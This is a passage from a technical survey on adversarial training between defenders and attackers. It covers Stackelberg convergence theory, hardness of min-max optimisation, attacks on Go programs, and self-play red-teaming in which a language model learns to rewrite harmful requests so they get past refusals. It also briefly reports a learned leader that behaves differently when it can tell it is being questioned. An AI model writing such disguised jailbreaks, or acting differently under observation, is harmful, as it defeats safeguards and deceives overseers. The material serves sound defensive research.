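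Prakash and colleagues' 2026 proof is limited too, since it covers only followers that are linear in their parameters.

### When the defender's value is concave

In the games of Goktas and colleagues, the leader acts first in every state, and the follower sees that action before choosing its own. The leader's action can also restrict the follower's choices. If the defender leads and its value V is concave, every local maximum of V is global, so gradient ascent on V finds the best commitment. For the attacker's problem to be equally easy, the defender's payoff J_D must be convex in the attacker's parameters φ.

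Limits on the follower's actions change the leader's gradient. In the zero-sum game J_D = −φ − θ², suppose the attacker's effort φ cannot exceed 1 − θ. The attacker's best response is always φ = 1 − θ, so the defender's value is V(θ) = −(1 − θ) − θ², which is largest at θ = ½. Following only the direct term, −2θ, would lead the defender to θ = 0. The direct term was enough in the earlier zero-sum games, but it is not enough here because the attacker's best response lies on a boundary that moves with θ.

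Goktas and colleagues correct for this with Lagrange multipliers, which measure how much the attacker would gain if its limit were slightly looser. In the example the multiplier is 1, and adding it to −2θ gives the correct slope, 1 − 2θ. The algorithm's inner loop estimates both the best response and the multipliers, and its outer loop then moves the leader one step. Cutting both ε and δ by a factor of ten takes about 10,000 times as many gradient estimates.

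The policies must be affine in the state for fixed parameters, and affine in the parameters for a fixed state. A policy that multiplies the state by a matrix of parameters meets this requirement, but a neural network with a hidden layer does not. The rewards and transitions also need the right curvature. Goktas and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is NP-hard without a concave V, even when J_D is concave in θ and convex in φ and the constraints are linear.

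The experiments use a pursuit game between two simulated cars, in which one car tries to reach a target area and the other, the leader, tries to block it. In 100 games against an opponent that moved at random, the car from the Stackelberg game won 95 and the car from a simultaneous-move version won 47. Against an opponent that chased it, the scores were 63 and 0. The policies were neural networks, so the theorem does not cover them. The two versions also differ in their rules, not just the order of play. The Stackelberg version forbids the car to enter the zone around its opponent, and the car loses only when it has no permitted move left. The simultaneous version allows the car to enter the zone, but penalises it and ends the game. Much of the difference in wins could come from the stricter rule.

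### Gradient domination

The convergence proof by Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich does not require concavity. Each policy in their games is a table with a separate probability for every action in every state. Each player sees the state, its own action and the reward, and follows its own policy gradient. Both players act at random some of the time, and at every step the episode ends with probability at least ζ.

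Their central lemma establishes gradient domination. For the attacker, leaving out a small error due to the random actions, it states that

J_D(θ, φ) − min over φ′ of J_D(θ, φ′) ≤ (C/ζ) · max over φ′ of ∇_φ J_D · (φ − φ′).

The inequality bounds how much more damage the attacker could do by a multiple of the improvement that the gradient predicts. An attack that looks optimal to first order is therefore close to the best possible attack.

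This works because the entries of a table can change independently. If a better attack exists, then in at least one state it visits, it chooses actions that would improve the current attack even if the attacker changed nothing elsewhere. The action probabilities in that state are separate parameters, so the gradient points towards those actions, provided the current attack reaches the state often enough. The coefficient C accounts for rarely visited states. It is at least as large as the share of time a best response spends in any state, divided by the probability that an episode starts there. If a best response spends half its time in a state where one episode in a thousand starts, C is at least 500, and the gradient must be correspondingly smaller to give the same guarantee.

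The same property holds for the defender, and together the two give a global result. Let the attacker learn so fast that it stays close to a best response φ*. It cannot get stuck at a weak attack, as it did in the cosine game, because a table has no bad local optima. Once the defender's gradient is small, θ is within some ε of the best reply to φ*, so

V(θ) = J_D(θ, φ*) ≥ max over θ′ of J_D(θ′, φ*) − ε ≥ max over θ′ of V(θ′) − ε.

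The last step holds because φ* cannot do more damage to any defence than the worst attack against that defence. V can have kinks, so the full proof uses a smoothed version of it. By the same chain, θ and φ* form an approximate Nash equilibrium, so these games, unlike the quadratic game, have no equilibrium that is Stackelberg but not Nash. The attacker still has to learn faster, because players with equal learning rates can circle forever even in a game with a single state.

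The theorem requires the defender to learn much more slowly than the attacker, with learning rates of order ε^10.5 and ε⁶ respectively. Ignoring constants, at ε = 0.1 the attacker's learning rate is about 32,000 times the defender's. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich did not try to optimise these exponents and expect that others can improve them. They also note that their games do not satisfy the two-sided PL condition, in which both players' returns meet the PL condition and convergence is geometric. Because the players' roles are interchangeable, the attacker's return must fail the PL condition in some of these games, whereas the meta-Stackelberg theorem assumes that it always meets the condition.

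The guarantee covers only the slow player, which suits a defender. It is also an average over training, so a defence picked at random from the run misses the optimum by at most ε in expectation, and the chance of missing by more than 10ε is at most 10%. Developers would normally deploy the final defence, which might be much worse. Averaging the tables would not help, because the argument for averaging needs concavity, which is absent here. In tests on randomly generated games, an extragradient method, in which players use gradients measured one step ahead, converged with equal learning rates, but Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich could not prove that it always does.

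### Why the argument fails for neural networks

A network uses the same weights in every state, so it cannot change its behaviour in one state alone. In a small example of this, an attacker chooses between exploits A and B twice, and the state records the first choice. Using A both times earns 1, using B both times earns ½, and using each once earns nothing. Of all episodes, 80% start at the beginning, 10% after a first use of A, and 10% after a first use of B.

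Suppose the attacker always uses B. If its policy is a table, the gradient points toward using A again after a first A, which earns 1 instead of 0. Once the attacker does this more than half the time, starting with A also becomes worthwhile, and the attacker reaches the optimum.

Now replace the table with a network so small that it gives A the same probability p in every state. The expected reward is

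0.8·[p² + ½(1 − p)²] + 0.1·p + 0.05·(1 − p).

At p = 0 the slope is −0.75, so always using B is a local optimum. It earns 0.45, while always using A earns 0.9. Gradient ascent from any p below about 0.31 ends at always using B, and a defender who trains against that attacker prepares for B instead of the more damaging A.

Larger networks are more flexible, but they also share weights across states, which lets them generalise to states they have not seen. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich left linear function approximation and softmax policies to later work, so their theorem does not cover every policy that fits in a table either. *Provably Efficient Policy Optimization for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2021) analyses policy gradients with function approximation, which replaces the table with a formula that has adjustable parameters.

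### The leader's learning problem

Both global theorems require a zero-sum game. Gerstgrasser and Parkes allow any rewards, and look for a learning problem whose best solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium. They set two conditions:

1. For every leader policy, the problem includes computing the follower's best response.
2. The leader's score is its return in the original game against that best response.

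An optimal leader policy in such a problem is, almost by definition, part of a Stackelberg equilibrium. This result requires no particular curvature, but it gives no convergence rate and does not show that the leader will find the optimum.

Several earlier systems break one of the conditions. Some stop training the follower before it has converged. Others count the leader's rewards while the follower is still learning, which favours strategies whose best responses are quick to learn. Gerstgrasser and Parkes reproduced this second problem in a modified version of the game about two friends choosing a restaurant, where a leader that collected rewards during the follower's training did not reliably find the equilibrium. Another test showed a further risk of warm starts, in which the follower keeps its policy between leader updates. The pair sometimes settled on the follower's favourite restaurant.

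Reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the environment responds only to the player's own actions. This assumption fails for a leader if the follower retrains where the leader can't observe it, because the follower's behaviour then changes without any cause in the leader's recorded episodes.

Gerstgrasser and Parkes therefore put the follower's adaptation inside the leader's episode. In the first part, the follower's algorithm queries the leader about how it would act in various situations. The leader receives each query as an ordinary observation and responds with an action, but gets no reward. Once the follower has found its best response, the two play the original game with the follower's policy fixed and with rewards. Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that the whole episode is a partially observable Markov decision process, a one-player problem in which the next state depends only on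 the current state and action, though the player may not see the full state. Standard algorithms are designed for such problems. The construction works for any follower that learns only by querying the leader.

The leader must also behave the same way during questioning and in the real game. When Gerstgrasser and Parkes gave it one extra input bit that marked the questions, it learned to threaten retaliation during questioning, which made the follower cooperate, and then to exploit the follower in the real game.

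### A leader that cannot learn to retaliate

Without the questioning phase, a reinforcement-learning leader can fail even against a perfect follower. The proof uses a repeated game with these payoffs, where the leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Follower cooperates | Follower defects |
|---|---|---|
| Leader cooperates | 0, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Leader defects | −1, −3 | −3, −2 |

In a single round, the leader gains 1 by cooperating and the follower gains 1 by defecting. The follower's payoff is 2 lower when the leader defects. Each player remembers only the other's last move.

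The leader's best commitment is tit-for-tat: cooperate first, then copy the follower's last move. The follower then gains 1 by defecting but loses 2 in the next round, so it always cooperates. The leader gets 0 per round, the most it can get. To find this policy, the leader must learn to defect after a defection.

Apart from the first move, the leader has four deterministic policies, and the follower best-responds to whichever one it faces.

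| Leader's reply to cooperation | Leader's reply to defection | Follower's best response | Leader's reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | Always defect | −2 |
| Cooperate | Defect | Always cooperate | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | Always defect | −2 |
| Defect | Defect | Always defect | −3 |

While the leader plays tit-for-tat, the follower never defects, so the leader gains experience of responding to a defection only under its other three policies. Under those policies, the follower defects whatever the leader does in a given round, because it has already chosen its response to the leader's policy as a whole. After a defection, cooperating earns −2 and defecting earns −3, and future rewards are the same either way. Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, therefore assigns cooperating the higher value. A policy gradient pushes in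 the same direction. Under both methods the leader stops retaliating, and the follower then defects in every round. Changing the learning rate or the amount of exploration does not prevent this.

The missing piece is the response term, since a threat works only by changing the follower's policy. The questioning phase supplies the missing experience by making the question "what do you do after a defection?" a step in the leader's own episode. If the leader otherwise cooperates, its total reward over the ten rounds that follow is 0 if it answers "defect" and −20 if it answers "cooperate". In experiments on a similar game, leaders with hidden questions failed at every learning rate tried. An evolutionary method succeeded even with hidden questions, because it compares the total returns of whole policies rather than assigning credit to single actions.

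The counterexample depends on the two players' shared interest in cooperation. In a strictly competitive game, whatever hurts the follower helps the leader, so the leader never has to learn a threat that would hurt itself to carry out. A defender faces this problem when its attacker has aims other than hurting the defender, such as profit, and deterring the attacker would hurt the defender too.

### Replacing the inner loop with a conditioned follower

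Training a follower from scratch after every leader update is slow. Gerstgrasser and Parkes instead train one follower in advance against many random leader policies. The follower sees each leader's outputs on a fixed list of queries and learns to choose a suitable response from them. When the leader trains, each episode opens with the same queries, and the follower responds without further learning.

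On twelve repeated two-action games, this method reached the best attainable leader reward in about 50,000 steps, including the follower's training. An earlier method that trained a new follower each time needed at least 500,000 steps, and in most of the harder games it was still well short of the optimum after two million. To check the result, Gerstgrasser and Parkes froze the leader and trained the follower further, but the follower did not improve.

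These games have only five states, so five questions describe a leader completely. Describing a network that reads images or text would take far more. Gerstgrasser and Parkes suggest using recurrent networks to infer the leader's policy from its behaviour. A conditioned follower is also reliable only for leaders similar to those it trained against, so a defender that moves outside that range may be facing a weak attacker without any sign of it.

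### Computing an optimal defence

Some of these limits come from the problem itself, so better algorithms would not remove them. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who sits between an agent and its environment and can alter the state or the agent's observations, actions or rewards, within constraints that keep the attack inconspicuous. If the defence is fixed and the rewards take finitely many values, the attacker's one-player problem is only polynomially larger than the original environment, so an optimal attack can be computed in polynomial time.

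Finding the best defence is much harder. If the attacker can falsify observations, the defender no longer knows the true state. McMahan and colleagues prove that even an approximately optimal defence is then NP-hard to compute, because defending against a single known attack of this kind is already a hard one-player problem. The result holds even if both sides react only to their current observations.

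One paper identifies two tractable cases when the defender sees the true state. In a zero-sum game, a polynomial-time algorithm finds an optimal defence. If episodes have a fixed length, the paper claims the same for an attacker with any objective. The method works backwards from the last step. The attacker sees the defender's actual action before interfering, so the algorithm can compute the attacker's reply to each action and choose the action with the best result for the defender.

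The second claim appears too strong for general-sum games, because working backwards does not account for threats. Suppose the attacker can steer the game to state X or state Y. In Y, the defender gets 5 and the attacker gets 1. In X, the defender's first action gives it 1 and the attacker 2, and its second gives both 0. Working backwards selects the first action, so the attacker steers to X and the defender gets 1. A defender committed to the second action would get 5, because the attacker would then steer to Y. This gap disappears in zero-sum games.

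McMahan and colleagues illustrate the zero-sum case on a ten-by-ten grid where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding lava. The undefended agent earned 3 without an attack and −160 when an attacker could change its moves. The optimal defence still earned 3 by taking a route that avoided the two areas where attacks were possible. "Polynomial time" here means polynomial in the number of states, which is enormous for an agent that reads images.

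### Finding even a stationary point

No known polynomial-time algorithm achieves even the weakest guarantee in the table above for general smooth zero-sum games. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) considers pairs (θ, φ) from which neither player can gain more than a small amount by a small move. Such pairs always exist if the permitted gain is large enough relative to the size of the move, but finding one is PPAD-complete, as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game. Deciding whether an approximate global Nash equilibrium exists is NP-hard.

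They also prove, without relying on any unproven assumption about complexity, that any algorithm that learns about the game only by querying returns and gradients, as every first-order method does, needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. For a single player, gradient ascent needs a number of queries proportional to 1/ε. The difference is that each step raises a single player's return, so gradient ascent can never come back to where it started, while two opposed players can cycle because there is no quantity that both of them increase.

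The 2020 proof requires joint constraints, under which one player's parameters limit the other's. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that if these constraints differ between the players, the problem is PPAD-hard even when the return is linear in each player's parameters. Two separate neural networks have no joint constraints, so for several years it was unclear whether the hardness results applied to them.

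*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) closes that gap by proving that the problem stays PPAD-hard when the only constraint is that each parameter lies between 0 and 1. Earlier hardness proofs for games made one player copy the other, which fails in a zero-sum game because the copied player gains by moving away. This proof instead encodes a circuit in the distances between the two players' parameters. It embeds a second PPAD-hard problem wherever the encoding could fail, so any solution of the game solves either the circuit or the second problem.

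The hardness proofs concern the same approximate first-order equilibria that Li and colleagues' theorem guarantees in a polynomial number of updates. The results are compatible because the theorem assumes the PL condition for the attacker, which the hard games must violate unless PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time. Local Stackelberg equilibria are no easier to find where they exist, since each of them also meets the first-order conditions. Hardness proofs apply to the worst games in a broad class, and the games that arise in training may be much easier, as those with tabular policies are. But a convergence guarantee for neural-network defenders has to use some property besides smoothness, of either the game or the networks, that the hard cases lack.

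## Testing a trained defence with a new attacker

No convergence theorem yet covers a defender and an attacker that are both ordinary neural networks, so developers have to judge a trained defence by attacking it. They freeze the defence θ, train new attackers against it from several starting points, and record the defender's return against each one. This test can prove that a defence is weak but not that it is strong.

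### A bound in one direction

In a zero-sum game, the defender's true worst case is V(θ), the minimum of J_D(θ, φ) over all attacks φ. If the test produces attackers φ₁, …, φ_k, then

V(θ) ≤ min over i of J_D(θ, φ_i),

because every trained attack is one of those in the minimum. The test result is therefore at least as high as the true worst case. An undertrained attacker makes the defence look safer than it is, and adding another attacker can only lower the estimate.

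Game theorists measure the weakness of a policy by its exploitability, the amount by which its worst-case return falls short of the value of the game. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) uses a learned attacker to find a lower bound on exploitability. In two small games where the exact figure is known, Liar's Dice and Leduc poker, neural-network attackers found between 86% and 97% of the true exploitability. The table shows results for three simple strategies in a much larger poker game. Its second attacker is an older method that combines a short search with a hand-written rule about poker.

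| Strategy under attack | Share found by the learned attacker | Share found by the poker rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always call | 69% | 99.1% |
| Play at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Each method missed about a third of one strategy's weakness, although all three strategies are very poor. A tester who ran both methods and kept the more damaging result would have found at least 98.9% of the weakness every time.

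The bound applies to expected returns, whereas a test averages over a limited number of episodes. The lowest of many such averages is partly due to chance, so a tester should choose the most damaging attacker on one set of episodes and measure its damage on another. The bound also requires opposed rewards. In the earlier tracing game, where effort lowers the attacker's reward, a half-trained attacker may use more effort than is best for its own return and hurt the defender more than a best response would. In general-sum games, testers therefore need to report the attacker's return as well.

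### Flat curves and small gradients

An attacker's learning curve often flattens long before the attacker has found the worst attack. The softmax attacker from earlier needs about a thousand steps to play its better action half the time, and after 500 steps it still plays that action with a probability of only 0.002. A test stopped at that point would show a flat curve and a tiny gradient.

Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against their own chess version of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing itself. The attacker learned to beat an early version of the agent but made no progress against versions trained for 100,000 batches or more. The agent was still beatable, since it could not defeat the standard chess program Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker never won a game and so had no wins to learn from. Repeated runs gave similar results,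 so agreement between random seeds is weak evidence that a defence is strong when none of the runs includes a win. A curriculum can help by first training the attacker against weaker versions of the defence, which it can sometimes beat.

A curve can also flatten because the attacker has reached a local optimum. In the cosine game with θ = 1, an attacker that follows its gradient from a random φ finds the strongest attack only half the time, and otherwise nearly always ends at the weaker local optimum. The chance that five random starts all miss the strongest attack is about 3%. If only one start in a hundred led to it, a tester would need 299 starts for a 95% chance of finding it.

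### What a sound test reports

The attacker's training budget should be reported alongside the budget of the inner loop that trained the defence. Against the earlier defence that had learned only to slow its attacker down, the damage is 0.01 after one attacker step, 0.10 after ten, 0.63 after 100 and 0.99 after 500, so a test with the inner loop's budget would measure only 0.01.

The attacker's whole learning curve is more informative than its last point, especially when compared with the curve of the same attack method against an undefended policy. If the method cannot break the undefended policy, its failure against the defence is little evidence that the defence works. The comparison also shows how much more training an attacker needs to break the defended policy, and that increase can be useful even if every attack eventually succeeds.

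Results depend on the random seeds used to train both the attacker and the defence. The relevant result across attackers is the worst one for the defender, because a successful attack can be obscured when it is averaged with failed ones. Readers also need to see the spread across training runs of the defence, since a developer deploys one policy, not the average of several.

The test should also specify the attacker's access. An attacker may see the defence's weights, query it freely, or only play against it, and less access generally makes weaknesses harder to find. A developer who gives the test attacker less access than real attackers have will overestimate the defence.

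Finally, V(θ) is the worst case over only the attacks the tester allowed. Testing a robot with pushes to its feet doesn't show how it handles pushes to its body, and testing it with sensor errors of at most ε doesn't show how it handles larger ones. The federated-learning attackers described earlier were also restricted, choosing only three numbers per round. Allowing more actions can uncover more attacks but makes the search harder, so a test with a wide set of actions and a small budget may find less than one with a narrow set.

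### Stationary policies that are vulnerable

Ordinary training often ends at policies that fail badly under such tests. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) studies attackers that slightly alter what an agent observes. In the paper's terms, a policy is first-order stationary if the gradient of its return is zero and the return does not curve upward in any direction. Standard training measures this return without an attack, while robust training measures it against the strongest attack. A policy can therefore meet the standard condition however much damage an attack would do.

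The two kinds of training need not conflict in principle. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that if the attacker may make only changes that leave the best action the same, some policy is optimal both with and without an attack. Gradient methods are not guaranteed to find it. For robust training, Li, Lv and colleagues bound the average squared gradient over K updates by

4σ·√(ΔL/K) + 2L_θφ²·δ/μ.

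σ² bounds the noise in the gradient, Δ is the gap between the initial and the best worst-case return, and L and L_θφ bound how fast gradients change. δ is the attacker's error, and μ measures the curvature of the attacker's problem. Quadrupling K halves the first term. The second term comes from inner-loop bias and shrinks only if the attacker improves. Even when both terms are small, the theorem guarantees only a stationary policy, and its assumption of locally strong curvature is hard for a neural network to satisfy.

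The experiments used four simulated robots and proximal policy optimisation. Each cell below gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under six kinds of attack. The mixed version adds some standard training to robust training, and BARPO is the method that Li, Lv and colleagues propose.

| Robot | Standard | Robust | Robust, mixed | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,699 / 1,130 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
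| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,997 / 1,086 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,390 / 1,185 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Robust training raised the lowest return for every robot but cut the ordinary return by between 32% and 72%. Li, Lv and colleagues attribute this cut to what they call reshaping. The strongest attack barely affects robust policies but sharply lowers the return of fragile ones, which creates valleys of low return between good policies. Suppose training has to pass through three policies with ordinary returns of 1, 2 and 3, and the strongest attack lowers these by 0, 2 and 0. Standard training can climb from the first policy to the third. Robust training uses the returns under attack, which are 1, 0 and 3, so it stays at the first policy, although the third is best with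 or without the attack.

In a game with two states and two actions, they found that about a third of starting policies ended at a poor stationary policy of this kind. They also proved that in some games, removing a single policy splits the set of robust policies into separate pieces. These results show that reshaping can happen, but the evidence for the robots is less direct, because one cannot infer the shape of the landscape from low returns alone.

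BARPO weakens the attacker during training. Its attacker looks for the altered observation that changes the defender's action probabilities most, as measured by KL divergence, whether or not the change does much damage. The defender maximises its return under that attack, and BARPO also mixes in some standard training. Even without the standard training, BARPO raised ordinary returns by 75% to 156% and the lowest returns by 4% to 209% compared with plain robust training, so the weaker attacker helps by itself. Mixing standard training into plain robust training also restored the ordinary return, but BARPO's lowest return was higher for all four robots.

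The new attacker no longer minimises the defender's return, so the defender's gradient needs the response term, which accounts for how the attacker changes when the defender does. BARPO is a practical training method, but it leaves this term out and so does not quite solve the nested problem it starts from.

The researchers trained 17 policies per method, reported the median one, and tested it with six attacks, two of which train a new adversary by reinforcement learning. The variety of attacks mattered, because random noise lowered the standard hopper's return by only 5%, to 2,923, while the most damaging learned attack lowered it to 79. One attack even raised the robustly trained hopper's return, from 2,101 to 3,156, so it was no use for measuring that policy's worst case. The lowest returns in the table are still only upper bounds on the worst-case return, because a seventh attack might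 lower them.

### Go programs and their successive attackers

The best-documented series of such tests comes from the board game Go, which suits them because it is zero-sum and its rules define every move an attacker can make. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained their attacker against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weaker versions. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights.

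The first attacker exploited KataGo's handling of the end of the game. It was trained with 0.13% of the compute used for KataGo and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from ending games too early. The old attacker lost all 1,000 games against the defended program, so testing with it alone would have made the defence look perfect. A new attacker, trained with 14% of KataGo's compute, won 95.7% of games against the defended program by exploiting a different weakness, KataGo's misjudgement of large groups of stones that form a ring.

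KataGo searched 4,096 positions, or visits, per move in those games, which made it much stronger than any human. More search helped but did not remove the weakness. At ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games against the version of KataGo without the added rule. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs. KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents was therefore a poor guide to its worst-case performance.

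KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions typical of the attack. The old attacker then won none of 50 games against the May 2023 version at 32 visits, although with so few games its true win rate could be as high as 7%. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days (days of computation on one graphics processor), and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

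Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences with new attackers. The first was KataGo's continued training on attack positions. The original attacker never beat the resulting program, but retraining the attacker with 8% of the compute used for the defence brought its win rate back to 92%. Win rates depend heavily on the amount of search. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that an attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits but 27% at 65,536. Another attacker, trained from an earlier and less specialised checkpoint, found a weakness unrelated to rings and won 91% of games at 512 visits. The developers added examples of both attacks to KataGo's training, but yet another attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

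The second defence trained the defender and the attacker in turn for nine rounds, much like the alternating blocks described earlier. In each round, the defender trained until its win rate stopped improving, and then the attacker trained against the new defender. Each defender soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the attacker it had trained against, but the final defender still lost to new attacks.

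| Attacker against the final defender | Visits per move | Attacker's wins | Compute, relative to the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| New attacker, trained separately | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| The same new attacker after further training | 4,096 | 4% | over 1,401 GPU days, then no progress |

The attacker from the ninth round won ten times as often as the attacker in the last row, against the same defender searching 16 times as many positions. The last row alone would have made the defender look secure, because the attacker was losing 96% of its games and the curve had flattened. The final attacker also beat the defenders from rounds five, six and eight, which had seemed unusually strong during training. Tseng and colleagues concluded that their own attackers had been stuck in local optima.

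For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches and combines the results, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Playing at 65,536 visits, this program lost 78% of its games to a retrained attacker. The convolutional design was therefore not the sole cause of the weakness, and they suspect training by self-play.

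All three defences made attacks somewhat harder, and defending against any one fixed attack took little compute. But the defenders did not generalise, even to variations on the ring attack that people handle easily. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders, which limited how many attacks the defence could learn from. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding faster ways to generate varied attacks, or updating the defence while attackers are still learning. The second idea resembles the adaptation in a meta-Stackelberg defence.

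Later work has not overturned these results. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines convolutional and transformer layers and reports that the network recognises ring-shaped groups more accurately. But the paper tests the network against the existing attacker from Wang and colleagues, which was not trained against it.

A study outside games did train a new attacker from scratch. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a neural network that identifies errors in a quantum computer. After adversarial training, successful attacks on the network's main weak point fell by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339. But the new attacker found a different weak point, which then accounted for most of the successful attacks.

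## Training language models against learned attackers

Companies train chat models to refuse requests for harmful help. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model comply anyway. Developers search for jailbreaks, a practice called red teaming, so they can train the model to resist them. In several recent systems, a second language model learns to write jailbreaks through reinforcement learning, while the target model learns to resist them. Both players are neural networks with billions of parameters, so the convergence theorems described earlier do not apply.

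### Two orders of play

The developer moves first by deploying the model, but the attacker moves first within each conversation. Let y_A be the attacker's prompt and y_D the defender's response.

Suppose the game is zero-sum and r(y_A, y_D) is the defender's reward. If the prompt comes first, the defender gets

min over y_A of max over y_D of r(y_A, y_D).

If the policy comes first, it gets

max over π_D of min over y_A of E[ r(y_A, y_D) ], with y_D drawn from π_D(· | y_A).

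These values are equal when π_D can be any rule from prompts to responses. The best such rule gives the best response to every prompt, so the defender loses nothing by committing to it in advance.

A network uses the same weights for every prompt, so the defender's value at an equilibrium of the conversation can be higher than any set of weights can achieve. Suppose a network cannot tell a certain harmful request from a harmless one and refuses both with probability p. The defender earns 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a mistake. If the developer could adjust p after seeing each request, the defender would always earn 1. With p fixed in advance, the defender earns 2p − 1 on the harmful request and 1 − 2p on the harmless one, and the attacker sends whichever request gives the defender less. The best commitment is p = ½, which earns 0.

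### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model as both attacker and defender. The method, Self-RedTeam, first appeared in 2025. The model receives a seed request and instructions to attack, then rewrites a harmful seed to disguise its intent or a harmless seed to make it look suspicious. It then answers the rewritten prompt as the defender. In each role, it reasons privately before writing the text that its opponent sees.

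A separate classifier, WildGuard, judges whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. The defender is rewarded for giving safe responses, refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, and the attacker receives the negative of that reward. Without the harmless prompts, the defender could win by refusing everything. Both also get a reward for using the right format, and the attacker gets another for preserving the seed's intent.

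The learning algorithm, REINFORCE++, is a policy-gradient method without a critic. Each step updates both roles, and training stops after 200 steps. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 keeps the model close to where it started. Liu and colleagues also mix in supervised training on the model's own earlier answers to ordinary requests, to preserve its conversational ability.

The safety theorem of Liu and colleagues assumes that the defender gets a reward of −1 for an unsafe response and at least 0 for a safe one, and that a refusal is always safe. Under these assumptions, the defender answers every prompt safely at a Nash equilibrium. If some prompt drew an unsafe response, the attacker could send it every time, so the defender's equilibrium return would be −1. But the defender could raise its return to at least 0 by refusing every prompt, so it would not be playing a best response, as an equilibrium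 requires. Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training converges to one.

Sharing weights can make convergence harder. Each step on the shared parameters ψ follows the sum of the two roles' gradients, so training can stop where these cancel, even though neither is zero. For example, let J_D = −(θ − 1)² + (φ + 1)² and J_A = −J_D. Separate players settle at θ = 1 and φ = −1. If they share a single parameter ψ, the summed gradient is −4ψ, so training settles at 0, which isn't the best choice for either role. A large model that receives different instructions for each role may have enough capacity to avoid this conflict, but the algorithm doesn't ensure that it will.

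The experiments cover models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. WildJailbreak is a collection of disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them, and AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to ordinary requests with those of a reference model. "Supervised" marks the extra training on ordinary requests.

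| Training | Attacks that succeed | Harmless lookalikes answered | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks, supervised | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, supervised | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Self-play without private reasoning | 30.8% | 94.8% | 37.7% |

On this test, training against a learning attacker reduced attack success by 13 points more than training against fixed attacks. It made almost no difference on DAN, a set of role-play jailbreaks collected from the internet (10.6% against 10.4%). The version without private reasoning was safer than the full method and almost as good at conversation. That did not hold for Llama 3.1, where leaving out the reasoning produced a model that answered only 52.8% of the harmless lookalikes.

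Self-play also kept the attacks varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its prompts, while in self-play no tactic appeared in more than 30%.

### Separate models and a stricter equilibrium

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) objects to both the shared weights and the choice of equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium only weakly constrains the defender's responses to prompts that the attacker never sends. Suppose the attacker always sends prompt A, for which the best response is a refusal worth 0. Prompt B has a helpful answer worth 1 and an unsafe one worth −1, and the defender would give each half the time. The defender's expected reward on B is 0, so the attacker gains nothing by switching to it, and the defender loses nothing because B never comes up. This is a Nash equilibrium, yet half of the defender's answers to B would be unsafe. When responses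 are random, the guarantee in Self-RedTeam's theorem covers only the average reward for each prompt.

Wen and colleagues instead use the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives a best response to every possible prompt, and the attacker chooses its prompts knowing this. They prove that every answer such a defender might give is safe, as long as each prompt has a safe fallback answer with a reward of at least 0. A best response includes only the answers with the highest reward, since any other answer would lower the average. These answers have rewards at least as high as the fallback's, so their rewards are also at least 0.

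That proof does not depend on the attacker. In effect, the theorem is that if a defender gives the best possible response to every prompt, all its responses are safe. A language model also samples its words from a softmax, which gives every response a nonzero probability. So it can approach this equilibrium but never reach it while it samples from the full distribution.

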